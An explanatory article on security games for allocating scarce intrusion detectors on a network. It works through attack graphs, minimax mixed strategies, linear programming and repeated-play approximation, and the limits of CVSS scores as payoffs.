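# Security games for allocating limited intrusion detection, from one-shot minimax to Markov games

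## The problem of watching a network with too few detectors

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few resources to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses what to attack. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. The best-known uses are in physical security. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) traces them to Los Angeles International Airport, where a system deployed in 2007 randomised the checkpoints on the roads leading in. Later systems scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. On a computer network, the scarce resource is the detector, meaning any monitoring tool that can catch an intrusion. A defender who can run only a few detectors has to decide where to put them, knowing that the attacker will look for places they don't cover.

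### Detectors and the routes past them

Suppose a network has four machines. An entry host, such as a public web server, faces the internet. Two inner hosts, A and B, sit behind it, and both can reach a data store that holds the records an intruder wants. The entry host has no direct connection to the data store, so an intruder who has taken over the entry host must go through A or B to reach the records.

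A network-based detector inspects the traffic that passes some point in the network. A host-based detector runs on one machine and records its system logs, running processes, and changes to files and settings. According to *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, organisations mostly put network detectors at boundaries, close to firewalls, and host detectors on critical machines such as public servers and servers with sensitive data. The bulletin recommends using both in most environments, because each detects some events that the other cannot. The advice is old, but NIST has not replaced the guide behind it, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalised it.

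Either kind of detector can miss an attack (a false negative) or raise an alert when there is no intrusion (a false positive, or false alarm). Loosening a detection rule to catch more variants of an attack usually causes more false alarms too, so a defender cannot simply raise the sensitivity.

To reason about where to put detectors, the defender needs a map of what an intruder could do, called an attack graph. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines it as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with the intruder achieving their goal. Each path is a chain of exploits, and each exploit supplies what the next one requires. For example, breaking into host A requires a network connection to A and a known flaw in A's software. This gives the intruder control of A, which provides a connection to the data store. The four-machine network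 has two such paths, one through each inner host.

*Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar network. The attacker starts with ordinary user access to a directory server and wants full control of a file server. The attacker can attack the file server directly from the directory server or go through a web server first. The defender can monitor traffic with Snort, a network detector that compares packets with signatures of known attacks, or monitor access to sensitive files with auditd, a logging tool built into Linux.

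### Why the defender cannot monitor everything

Processing load is one obstacle to putting a detector on every machine in a real network. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured how much extra processor time a Linux machine spends when it records security events. With the leanest recording method they tried, and only one type of event recorded, the overhead was 0.76% for a machine serving network connections, 1.15% for one launching programs and 8.12% for one creating files. Complete monitoring systems added more overhead. The best performer, eAudit, added 5.9% on the network workload and 12% on the file workload, and lost no events. CamFlow added 55% and 45%, and still lost about 95% of the events on both. These systems try to reconstruct the history of everything on a machine, which is more than many detectors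 do, so the worst figures are not typical, but they show that heavy monitoring can slow a machine down and still leave gaps in the record. Signature-based network detectors have a comparable weakness. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) notes that Snort often falters when it has many signatures to check or heavy traffic to inspect.

Analysts' time is probably the tighter limit. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied a commercial security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for client organisations. Over 390 days, the detection rules for two clients produced about 30 million alerts, and the centre reported 42 incidents. That is roughly 77,000 alerts a day and 700,000 per incident. The count includes rules the centre had already switched off as too noisy, so analysts never faced all of these alerts, but switching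 off rules is also a way of rationing attention. Some clients ask the centre to monitor only key assets such as servers. Daily alert volumes vary by orders of magnitude between centres, and *From Hype to ROI* (2026) points out that no standard benchmark exists.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts. If 100 of a million events belong to attacks, a detector that flags 99% of attack events and only 1% of harmless ones will flag 99 attack events and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. Attacks are rare enough in practice that the ratio can be much worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Analysts under such a load start to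 skim alerts or suppress whole classes of them. Adding a detector can therefore lower the chance that anyone notices an alert about a real attack.

Licences add to the cost. Many organisations feed their logs into a central platform that searches them and raises alerts, and most vendors charge by the quantity of data the platform takes in, according to the official guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). Configuring the platform and continually adjusting it can also occupy several staff full-time. As a result, coverage is usually partial. The practitioners' volume of the same guidance describes an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and so has a blind spot at the other two.

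Suppose these limits leave the defender of the four-machine network with one detector to place on an inner host. Every route passes through both the entry host and the data store, but each has drawbacks as a place for a detector. The entry host receives all kinds of traffic from the internet, so a detector there would raise many false alerts. The data store does the file-heavy work for which Houssel and colleagues measured the highest overheads, and an alert there may come too late to save the data. Many defenders would monitor the data store anyway, and would then face the same choice about where to put the next detector.

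### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

In game-theoretic terms, the players are the defender and the attacker, and a pure strategy is one complete plan for either player. The defender's pure strategy is a placement, which specifies where every detector runs. The attacker's may be a target or a whole route. The number of placements grows quickly with the number of hosts. Two detectors can be placed on four hosts in six ways and on twenty hosts in 190.

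A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the player draws one pure strategy from it each time. The defender's mixed strategy gives every target a coverage probability, the chance that a detector is monitoring it. If the defender draws once a day, a target with a coverage probability of 0.5 has a detector on half the days, on average, and none on the others.

A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome. Here payoffs will usually be the defender's losses, which the defender wants to keep small. Suppose a theft from the data store causes a loss of 10 units, and a detector on an inner host stops any theft that goes through that host. If the defender puts the detector on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4, an attack through A succeeds 40% of the time. Its expected loss, the average over the possible draws, is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. The expected loss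 from an attack through B is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent strategy. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and knows those odds, the best response is to go through B. That goal makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player loses, the other gains. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be opposite. For example, an intruder might value the stolen records at far less than their loss costs the defender.

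A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. It is appealing because it is stable. An attacker who works out the defender's strategy has no reason to switch, and neither does the defender. The outcome may still not be good for the defender.

### Two routes and one perfect sensor

Chowdhary and colleagues reject the simplest policy, which is to find one good placement of detectors and keep it, because attackers scout a system before they strike and will sooner or later learn a fixed placement and go around it. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point as a theorem, using one small example to prove that a game between a defender and an intruder need not have a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

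Two separate routes lead to two different targets. On the four-machine network, these could be the links from the entry host to A and to B, with something worth stealing on each inner host. The defender has one perfect sensor, which catches every intruder on the route where it sits. The attacker may take either route, both at once, or neither. The payoffs below come from Lin and colleagues, and each player tries to maximize their own. A successful intrusion gives the defender −1 and the attacker 3, and a detected one gives the defender 1 and the attacker −1. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

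| Defender's placement | Attack route 1 | Attack route 2 | Attack both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | −2, 6 |
| Sensor on route 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Sensor on route 2 | −1, 3 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |

If the attacker stays at home, both players get 0. With no sensor, the attacker's best response is to take both routes and collect 6. The defender can then raise its payoff from −2 to 0 by putting the sensor on either route, so this pair of strategies is unstable.

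With the sensor on route 1, the attacker earns 2 by attacking both routes but 3 by attacking route 2 alone, so it attacks only route 2. The defender then gets −1 and would get 1 by moving the sensor to route 2, so it moves the sensor. The attacker's best response is now to attack route 1, which makes the defender want to move the sensor back, and the cycle repeats. These are the only two placements, so no pair of sensor placement and attack is stable.

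The defender and the attacker each have a best choice that depends on what the other does. Better equipment would not remove this difficulty, which arises in the example even though the map is very simple and the sensor never misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

Suppose instead that the defender tosses a fair coin to place the sensor, and the attacker knows about the coin but not how it landed. Attacking a single route now earns 3 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 1. Attacking both earns 2, because exactly one of the two attacks always succeeds. So the attacker attacks both, and the defender gets 0. Against a double attack the sensor does equally well on either route, which means the defender has no reason to change either. The coin toss and the double attack form a Nash equilibrium. (So does the double attack with any coin that picks route 1 between a quarter and three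 quarters of the time.)

A fixed placement gives the defender −1 once the attacker has learned it, but randomising the placement of the same single sensor raises this to 0. Every game with finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium when the players can randomise, so there is always a pair of strategies from which neither the attacker nor the defender can gain by switching alone.

### What the modeller must settle first

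The coin toss works because of the example's assumptions, most importantly that the attacker cannot see how the coin landed. Anyone who models a real network has to choose such assumptions deliberately, and four of them largely determine which game results.

The choice of model depends on what the attacker knows, and Lin and colleagues separate three cases. In the first, the players choose without observing each other, and Nash equilibrium is the natural solution. In the second, the attacker has watched for long enough to learn the defender's probabilities, but not the placement drawn today. The defender then in effect moves first, and should pick the mixed strategy that does best once the attacker has responded to it. In the third and worst case, the attacker sees the actual placement before choosing a route, and randomising gains the defender nothing. Which case applies depends partly on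 whether an intruder can tell from inside a machine that a detector is running there, since the placement is then not really secret.

The modeller must also decide whether the players' payoffs are exactly opposed. Zero-sum games are much easier to handle because, by the minimax theorem, the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the largest one the attacker can force. But the assumption can distort the model. Chowdhary and colleagues treat their game as zero-sum and also subtract points from the defender for running a detector. In their payoff table, an attacker who does nothing while the defender monitors the web server gains 2 points because the defender loses 2. Real intruders get no such benefit from a victim's running costs. The two-route example is general-sum, since the attacker gains 3 from a successful intrusion and the defender loses only 1.

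A one-shot game may be enough if an attack finishes before the defender next moves the detectors, with whole routes as the attacker's strategies. Slower attacks let the defender move detectors between steps, so the model needs a state for each stage the intruder may have reached. Chowdhary and colleagues warn against treating each step as a separate attack. A defender who does so may guard a web server against a high-impact attack and neglect a minor flaw on the path to the storage server, where the serious damage would happen.

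In a game with several states, the defender may not know which state the game is in. Chowdhary and colleagues assume that both players know. They also assume that the intruder stays undetected until the next attempted exploit, which is hard to reconcile with the first assumption. A defender who has only a stream of alerts, most of them false, can at best form a belief, a probability distribution over where the intruder might be. Modelling that belief is more realistic, but Sinha and colleagues list such partial observability among the kinds of uncertainty that can greatly increase the computation needed to find a strategy.

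## Computing the best mixed strategy in a one-shot game

The easiest game to solve is a zero-sum game played once, in which neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. Suppose a small network has a customer database worth 10 units to the defender, a mail server worth 6 and a test machine worth 3. The attacker attacks one host. The defender has one detector, which catches every attack on the host where it runs, and a detected attack does no damage. The defender's losses are as follows:

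| Detector on | Attack on database | Attack on mail server | Attack on test machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Mail server | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Test machine | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If the detector always stays on the database, an attacker who learns this will attack the mail server, and the defender loses 6. Randomising with equal probabilities is worse than this fixed placement, because an attack on the database then succeeds two times in three, for an average loss of 6.67. Coverage in proportion to value, at 10/19, 6/19 and 3/19, does better, but the database is still the weakest point, with an expected loss of 4.74.

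### Equalising the losses

If a host is worth v and has coverage probability c, the expected loss from an attack on it is v(1 − c). The attacker will choose the host with the largest expected loss. If some covered host has a smaller expected loss, the defender can lower the maximum by moving a little coverage from that host to those with the largest loss. The best mixed strategy leaves no room for this improvement, so every covered host has the same expected loss, t, and every uncovered host is worth t or less.

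Suppose first that the defender covers all three hosts. Each needs a coverage probability of 1 − t/v, and with one detector these probabilities must add up to 1:

3 − t(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 1

This gives t = 3.33. But the test machine would then need a coverage probability of 1 − 3.33/3, or −0.11, which is impossible. Even with no protection, the test machine can cost the defender only 3, so covering it wastes the detector. With the other two hosts alone, the condition becomes

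2 − t(1/10 + 1/6) = 1

and t = 3.75. The database gets a coverage probability of 0.625 and the mail server 0.375. An attack on either costs 3.75 on average and an attack on the test machine costs 3, so the attacker has nothing better than 3.75. That is a little over half of the 6.67 that uniform coverage allows, with the same detector.

The calculation works for any number of hosts when each perfect detector covers one host. For every m, the defender divides (m − k) by the sum of 1/v over the m most valuable hosts, where k is the number of detectors and v is a host's value. The largest result is the minimax value. In the example, m = 2 gives 3.75 and m = 3 gives 3.33, so the attacker and defender both randomize over only the two most valuable hosts.

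### Two linear programs and the minimax theorem

Many games don't reduce to a formula like this, for example when one detector watches several hosts or several attack routes pass through the same host. A linear program covers all of these cases. It minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables.

Let L(i, j) be the defender's loss when the defender uses placement i and the attacker uses attack j. Let x(i) be the probability of placement i. The defender's program is:

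- minimise t
- subject to Σᵢ x(i) L(i, j) ≤ t for every attack j
- with Σᵢ x(i) = 1 and every x(i) ≥ 0.

The program needs one constraint for each pure attack and none for mixed attacks, because the loss from a mixed attack is an average of the losses from pure ones and so can't exceed the largest of them.

The attacker has a matching problem. Let y(j) be the probability of attack j. The attacker wants the largest loss, s, that they can be sure of causing wherever the detectors are:

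- maximise s
- subject to Σⱼ L(i, j) y(j) ≥ s for every placement i
- with Σⱼ y(j) = 1 and every y(j) ≥ 0.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two problems have the same answer in every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. In symbols, the minimax theorem states that

minₓ maxᵧ Σᵢⱼ x(i) L(i, j) y(j) = maxᵧ minₓ Σᵢⱼ x(i) L(i, j) y(j).

The left side is the loss when the defender chooses probabilities first and the attacker responds to them. The right side is the loss when the attacker chooses first. By the theorem, the order does not affect the loss, as long as the players reveal only their probabilities and not the actions drawn from them.

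Von Neumann's proof came about twenty years before linear programming. A shorter proof uses duality, the theory that pairs each linear program with a second one. Half of this proof doesn't need duality. Suppose strategy x guarantees the defender a loss of at most t, and strategy y guarantees the attacker at least s. When the defender plays x and the attacker plays y, the expected loss is an average of numbers no larger than t and also an average of numbers no smaller than s, so s ≤ t.

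It remains to show that the best s and the best t leave no gap. Attach a price y(j) ≥ 0 to each attack's constraint in the defender's program, and a price s, of either sign, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the priced constraints to the objective gives

t + Σⱼ y(j) [Σᵢ x(i) L(i, j) − t] + s [1 − Σᵢ x(i)].

If x and t satisfy the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative. The minimum of this expression over all t and all non-negative x is therefore a lower bound on the defender's best loss. Collecting the terms in t and x turns it into

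s + t [1 − Σⱼ y(j)] + Σᵢ x(i) [Σⱼ L(i, j) y(j) − s].

If the y(j) don't add up to 1, varying t can make the expression arbitrarily negative. Varying x can do the same if any placement i has Σⱼ L(i, j) y(j) < s. Otherwise, the minimum is s. So the best lower bound of this kind is the largest s for which the y(j) are probabilities and every placement gives at least s, which is the attacker's program. By strong duality, a linear program with a finite optimum has the same optimum as its dual. The defender's program has a finite optimum because any probabilities are feasible if t is large enough, and t can't fall below the smallest entry in the table. Therefore, the best s equals the best t.

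Any optimal x is a best response to any optimal y, and vice versa, so every such pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and the defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker will play.

### Why the attacker prefers the mail server

In the example, the attacker's program gives a probability of 0.375 for the database and 0.625 for the mail server. The attacker therefore chooses the mail server, worth 6, more often than the database, worth 10, which may look odd for someone who wants to do damage.

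The reason is that the attacker's probabilities have to make both hosts equally good places for the detector. A detector on the database prevents an expected loss of 10 times the probability of an attack there, and one on the mail server prevents 6 times the corresponding probability. If these products differ, the defender puts the detector where the product is larger. If the attacker splits the attacks evenly, the detector goes on the database, half of the attacks fail, and the other half cause a loss of 6 each, for an average of 3. If the attacker chooses the database with probability 0.625, the detector again goes there and the average loss falls to 2.25. When the probabilities are 0.375 for the database and 0.625 for the mail server, in inverse proportion to the hosts' values, both products are 3.75 and the defender gains nothing by favouring either host.

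The defender's logs may therefore show more attacks on the mail server than on the database. The database attracts fewer attacks because the detector is there more often, so it would be a mistake to respond by moving the detector to the mail server.

### Checking a solution

The two programs also make it possible to check an answer without trusting the software that produced it. For a proposed x, the largest expected loss over all attacks is an upper bound on the minimax value. For a proposed y, the smallest expected loss over all placements is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, both strategies are optimal.

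With coverage of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, the expected losses from the three attacks are 3.75, 3.75 and 3, so the defender loses at most 3.75 on average. With attack probabilities of 0.375, 0.625 and 0, the expected losses under the three placements are 3.75, 3.75 and 7.5, so no placement can bring the average loss below 3.75. Because these two bounds are equal, both strategies are optimal.

The same test measures the error in an approximate answer. Suppose someone rounds the coverage to 0.6 and 0.4 and the attack probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. The defender's largest loss is now 4.0 and the attacker's guarantee is 3.6. Without knowing the true value, the defender can tell that the rounded coverage is at most 0.4 units worse than the best possible. (It is in fact 0.25 worse.)

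### What the value guarantees

With the optimal coverage, the defender's expected loss from each attack is at most 3.75. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, the table of losses and the method of calculation, or wants something other than maximum damage, because the defender's program has a constraint for every attack, including those that a sensible attacker would never try. If the defender knows that the attacker isn't trying to maximize these losses, another strategy may do better.

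Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, describe how a defender would use such a strategy. The defender has sensors, such as security cameras, that can each point in several directions. At every scheduling cycle, perhaps daily or hourly, the defender draws a new combination of directions. Over a long period, no other schedule can guarantee better detection against a rational intruder. The researchers add that the defender's results can only improve if the intruder is less than fully rational, though the results may also stay the same. In the three-host game, an intruder who attacks the database every day without thinking still causes an average loss of 3.75, and only an attack on the test machine brings the average below that.

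The minimax strategy limits the defender's worst-case expected loss, but it gives up the chance to exploit a predictable intruder. A defender who was certain that the intruder would always choose the database could leave the detector there and lose nothing. But if the intruder then switched to the mail server, the defender would lose 6.

The value, 3.75, is also an average, not the loss from any single attack. When both players use their optimal strategies, 47% of attacks fail, 39% succeed against the mail server for a loss of 6, and 14% succeed against the database for a loss of 10. A defender who could not survive a loss of 10 would need to give that outcome a larger number in the table.

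The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't see where the detector is before choosing a target. An attacker who can see it will attack the mail server when the detector is on the database, and the database when it is on the mail server. The average loss is then 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5, which is twice the value of the game and more than the 6 the defender would lose by leaving the detector on the database permanently. The average loss is also 7.5 if the attacker can attack both hosts before the defender draws again and catching one attack doesn't stop the other. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the table has no column for a double attack.

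The program can't correct errors in the table either. If the mail server is really worth 8, the loss from an attack there is 0.625 × 8 = 5, so the guarantee of 3.75 computed from the table doesn't hold.

### A second detector, or a weaker one

With two detectors, the coverage probabilities must add up to 2. Covering all three hosts now works:

3 − t(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 2

The value is 5/3, or about 1.67, and the coverage is 5/6 for the database, 13/18 for the mail server and 4/9 for the test machine. The test machine was not worth covering when the attacker could expect 3.75 elsewhere, but it becomes worth covering once better protection pushes that figure below 3.

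Each placement of two detectors leaves exactly one host open, so the coverage probabilities directly determine the defender's mixed strategy. The defender should leave the database open with probability 1/6, the mail server with probability 5/18 and the test machine with probability 5/9. (In larger networks, turning coverage probabilities into a distribution over placements takes more work.) In this game, the attacker's optimal probabilities are the same three numbers, so the test machine receives more than half of the attacks even though it is worth least.

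The values also show how much each detector saves. With no detectors, the defender loses 10 units per attack. The first detector saves 6.25 of these, the second about 2.08 and the third the remaining 1.67. A defender can compare these savings with the price of another licence or the analysts' time another detector would need. The savings depend on good placement, since two detectors spread evenly over the three hosts leave an expected loss of 3.33 on the database, only slightly below the 3.75 from one detector placed well.

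If the defender's one detector catches only 80% of attacks on the host it covers, an attack on a host worth v with coverage probability c causes an expected loss of v(1 − 0.8c). Equalising the expected losses on the two valuable hosts gives a loss of 4.5, with coverage of 0.6875 for the database and 0.3125 for the mail server. If the defender kept the old probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, an attack on the database would cause an expected loss of 5. The attacker's best probabilities don't change, because the weaker detector reduces the preventable loss on both hosts by the same proportion.

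As the detection rate falls, the detector should spend more of its time on the database, until at 40% it should stay there permanently. At that rate, an attack on the database causes an expected loss of 6 even with full coverage, the same as an attack on the unprotected mail server, so moving any coverage away from the database would increase the worst-case loss. Below 40%, the attacker prefers the database even though the detector is always there. Randomising therefore helps only if the detection rate is above 40%.

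### Approximating the solution by repeated play

The defender's linear program has a variable for every placement, which is its main practical weakness. In an example from Bhargav and colleagues, ten sensors with four possible directions each give the defender 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) pure strategies, and the program may be too large to solve.

An alternative is to simulate the game repeatedly, improving the strategies over time. In the multiplicative weights method, one simulated player keeps a weight for each pure strategy and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the method multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how well that strategy would have done. If there are far fewer attacks than placements, it makes sense to keep weights for the attacker and have the defender choose a best response each round.

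In the three-host game, the method starts by giving the attack on each host a weight of 1. The defender places the detector where it prevents the largest expected loss. The method then multiplies each attack's weight by e^(ηg), where g is the damage the attack would have done divided by the maximum of 10, and η is the step size, here 0.5. An attack that would have done 10 units of damage gains 65% in weight, one that would have done 6 gains 35%, and one that the detector would have caught gains nothing.

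| Round | Attack probabilities (database, mail server, test machine) | Detector on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Database |
| 2 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.33 | Database |
| 3 | 0.24, 0.44, 0.32 | Mail server |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.36, 0.31 | Database |
| 5 | 0.28, 0.41, 0.31 | Database |
| 6 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.30 | Mail server |

The strategies keep changing from round to round, and the defender plays a pure strategy in each one, so the useful result is the average over the rounds. After six rounds, the detector has spent two thirds of the time on the database and one third on the mail server. If the defender uses these fractions as coverage probabilities, the loss is at most 4.0. The attacker's average probabilities guarantee a loss of at least 3.35. By the check from the two programs, the value of the game therefore lies between 3.35 and 4.0.

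How quickly the averages must improve follows from the total weight. Let there be n attacks and T rounds, and let G be the total of g over all rounds for whichever attack would have done best. The total weight at the end is at least e^(ηG), since it includes that attack's weight. In each round, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηa + η²/8), where a is the average of g under the attacker's current probabilities. (This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.) Starting from a total of n and taking logarithms gives

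G − A ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8,

where A is the sum of a over the rounds. The step size η = √(8 ln n / T) makes the right side as small as possible, at √(T ln n / 2).

Because the defender best-responds every time, the expected loss in each round is at most the minimax value. It follows that the defender's average strategy has a worst-case loss no more than

R √(ln n / (2T))

above the minimax value, where R is the largest loss in the table. The attacker's average strategy falls short of the value by no more than the same amount.

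Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 units in the three-host game takes about 5,500 rounds, and each further decimal place multiplies the number of rounds by 100, so 0.01 units takes about 550,000. The guarantee is often pessimistic. After six rounds, the guaranteed limit on the error is still more than 3 units, but the actual error was 0.25. The number of strategies matters much less than the accuracy, because only its logarithm enters the formula. A game with a million attacks needs about 13 times as many rounds as a game with three, although each round also takes longer.

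More refined versions reach an error of ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² of the basic method. Theorists are still reducing the computation required. *Nearly-Tight Oracle Complexity of Packing and Covering Linear Programs* (2026) cites a paper from the same year in which Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford solve such games with a near-optimal number of multiplications of the loss table by a vector.

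Each round still requires a best response, and searching a million placements for one would be slow. Bhargav and colleagues avoid this search by using the negative logarithm of the probability that every sensor misses the intruder as the payoff. If the sensors fail independently, this payoff is a sum with one term for each sensor, so the defender can choose the best of four directions for each of the ten sensors separately, with only forty comparisons per round.

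This convenience changes the game, however. Bhargav and colleagues point out that minimising a probability is equivalent to maximising its negative logarithm. This is true for a fixed schedule and a fixed path, but not for averages, which matter to players who randomise. For example, a schedule that misses 1% of intruders half the time and all of them the other half scores higher on the logarithmic scale than one that always misses 20%, yet it lets through 50.5% of intruders on average. A defender who wants to catch as many intruders as possible should recompute the plain probability of a miss before adopting a schedule found this way.

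### Strongly polynomial linear programming

For games of moderate size, an exact linear programming solver remains the simplest choice. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. It is fast in practice, but there was no proof that it always finishes in a reasonable time. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method became the first with a polynomial bound, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Interior-point methods followed in 1984.

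In these bounds, the size of the problem includes the number of binary digits in the data. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that when the numbers need more digits, each arithmetic operation in the ellipsoid method takes longer, and the bound on the number of operations rises too. The bound is therefore higher for a game with losses recorded to twelve decimal places than for a game with losses of 10, 6 and 3, even though their tables have the same shape.

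A strongly polynomial algorithm removes that dependence. The number of basic operations, such as additions, multiplications and comparisons, is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone, and the intermediate numbers stay reasonably short. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that whether linear programming has such an algorithm was the ninth of the problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set for the twenty-first century. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described it as an outstanding open question.

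OpenAI answered it on 24 November 2026 with a preprint, *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, which gives such an algorithm. Kalai (2026) reported the discovery four days later in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses part of the preprint to solve a different class of games, in which the players take turns and see every move.

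The part they adapt is a search procedure that resembles the repeated play above. It keeps a large pool of simulated experts, each with some wealth, and uses that wealth to propose a list of prices. The answer to each proposal gives a direction in which to move each price. The procedure then multiplies each expert's wealth by a factor that depends on how well the expert's guesses fit the answer. In the version that Lu and colleagues prove correct, the bound on the number of proposals grows with the sixtieth power of the number of prices. This is a worst-case bound, not a measured running time, but it shows that a polynomial bound does not guarantee a practical program.

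For security games, the result means that a defender can compute an exact minimax strategy in a number of operations that depends only on how many placements and attacks the table has, not on the precision of the losses. This changes little for someone placing detectors, because the sorting formula already solves games like the three-host example in a handful of operations. Éva Tardos had also found an algorithm in 1986 that is strongly polynomial when the numbers in the constraints are small integers, as they are in a table of rough estimates from 0 to 10.

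The preprint also does not reduce the number of placements. A bound that is polynomial in the size of the table is of little help when ten sensors produce a table with a million rows, or when a Markov game requires a new solution for every state at every step.

OpenAI released a second result on the same day, which disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It shows that some regions have corners so far apart that no corner-to-corner path between them has polynomial length, so the textbook simplex method can't have a polynomial bound. Huiberts, who studies the method, expects little practical effect. The smallest region in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and working solvers don't follow the textbook method anyway. For example, they shift the constraints slightly as they go, and Huiberts and colleagues have proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial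 time.

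## Choosing payoffs, detection rates and costs

The guarantee in the three-host game depends on its assumed values of 10, 6 and 3. On a real network, someone has to supply these values.

The defender can estimate relative losses instead of pricing every host, judging for example that the database matters about three times as much as the test machine. This is enough because multiplying all the losses by the same positive number leaves the best mixed strategy unchanged. Adding the same amount to every cell also leaves it unchanged. Absolute amounts matter when the table also includes something with its own unit, such as the cost of running a detector.

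Researchers mostly use stand-ins for these values. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) measures damage to a water network by the number of pipes whose monitoring an attacker has compromised. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) draws losses at random between 1 and 10. Chowdhary and colleagues use vulnerability scores, which have the advantage of being public.

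### What a vulnerability score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines an impact score, which measures the harm a successful exploit does to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, with an exploitability score, which measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw. Chowdhary and colleagues use the impact score as the damage from an attack, which gives 7 for the flaw on their web server and 10 for the one on their file server. They derive the chance that an attack succeeds from the exploitability score.

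CVSS was not built for either use. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, in *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, describe it as a framework for communicating the characteristics and impacts of vulnerabilities. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, states in a section heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which distributes the scores, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

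The impact score is a poor measure of loss because it describes only the flaw, so the same flaw gets the same base score on a test machine as on a customer database. CVSS has extra metrics for adjusting a score to a particular organisation, but NVD doesn't fill these in, so the defender has to. NVD also assumes the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a flaw may score 10 only because little is known about it outside the company.

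The scale is also a problem, because a score of 10 doesn't mean twice the loss of a score of 5. Suppose a defender with one perfect detector treats the scores of 7 and 10 as losses. The formula for the one-shot game gives coverage of 41% for the web server and 59% for the file server. If the real losses are 7 and 70, the best coverage is 9% and 91%, with an expected loss of 6.4. With the coverage based on scores, the expected loss from an attack on the file server is 28.8.

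Exploitability is an even weaker stand-in for the probability of success. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) gives statistics for about 650 flaws, whose median exploitability score under CVSS version 2 was 8.6 out of 10. That score isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean an 86% chance of success. The same flaws had a median of 0.04 on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A security game instead needs the chance that an attempt succeeds once this attacker has chosen it, and attempts on a flaw that few people bother to exploit may succeed every time. Chowdhary and colleagues plan to relax their assumption that exploitability scores give accurate probabilities.

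CVSS is also a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took 38,368 flaws published in 2025, reconstructed their scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. Of the 40 flaws that later entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the CVSS selection included 5 and the EPSS selection 16. A random 5% would have included 2 on average. For the first quarter of 2026 the counts were 4 and 3 out of 11, too few to separate the two systems. In the 2025 CVSS selection, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that scored 9.8, from a larger group with the same score. In a game, tied scores mean equal payoffs, so CVSS often can't distinguish between the targets that matter most.

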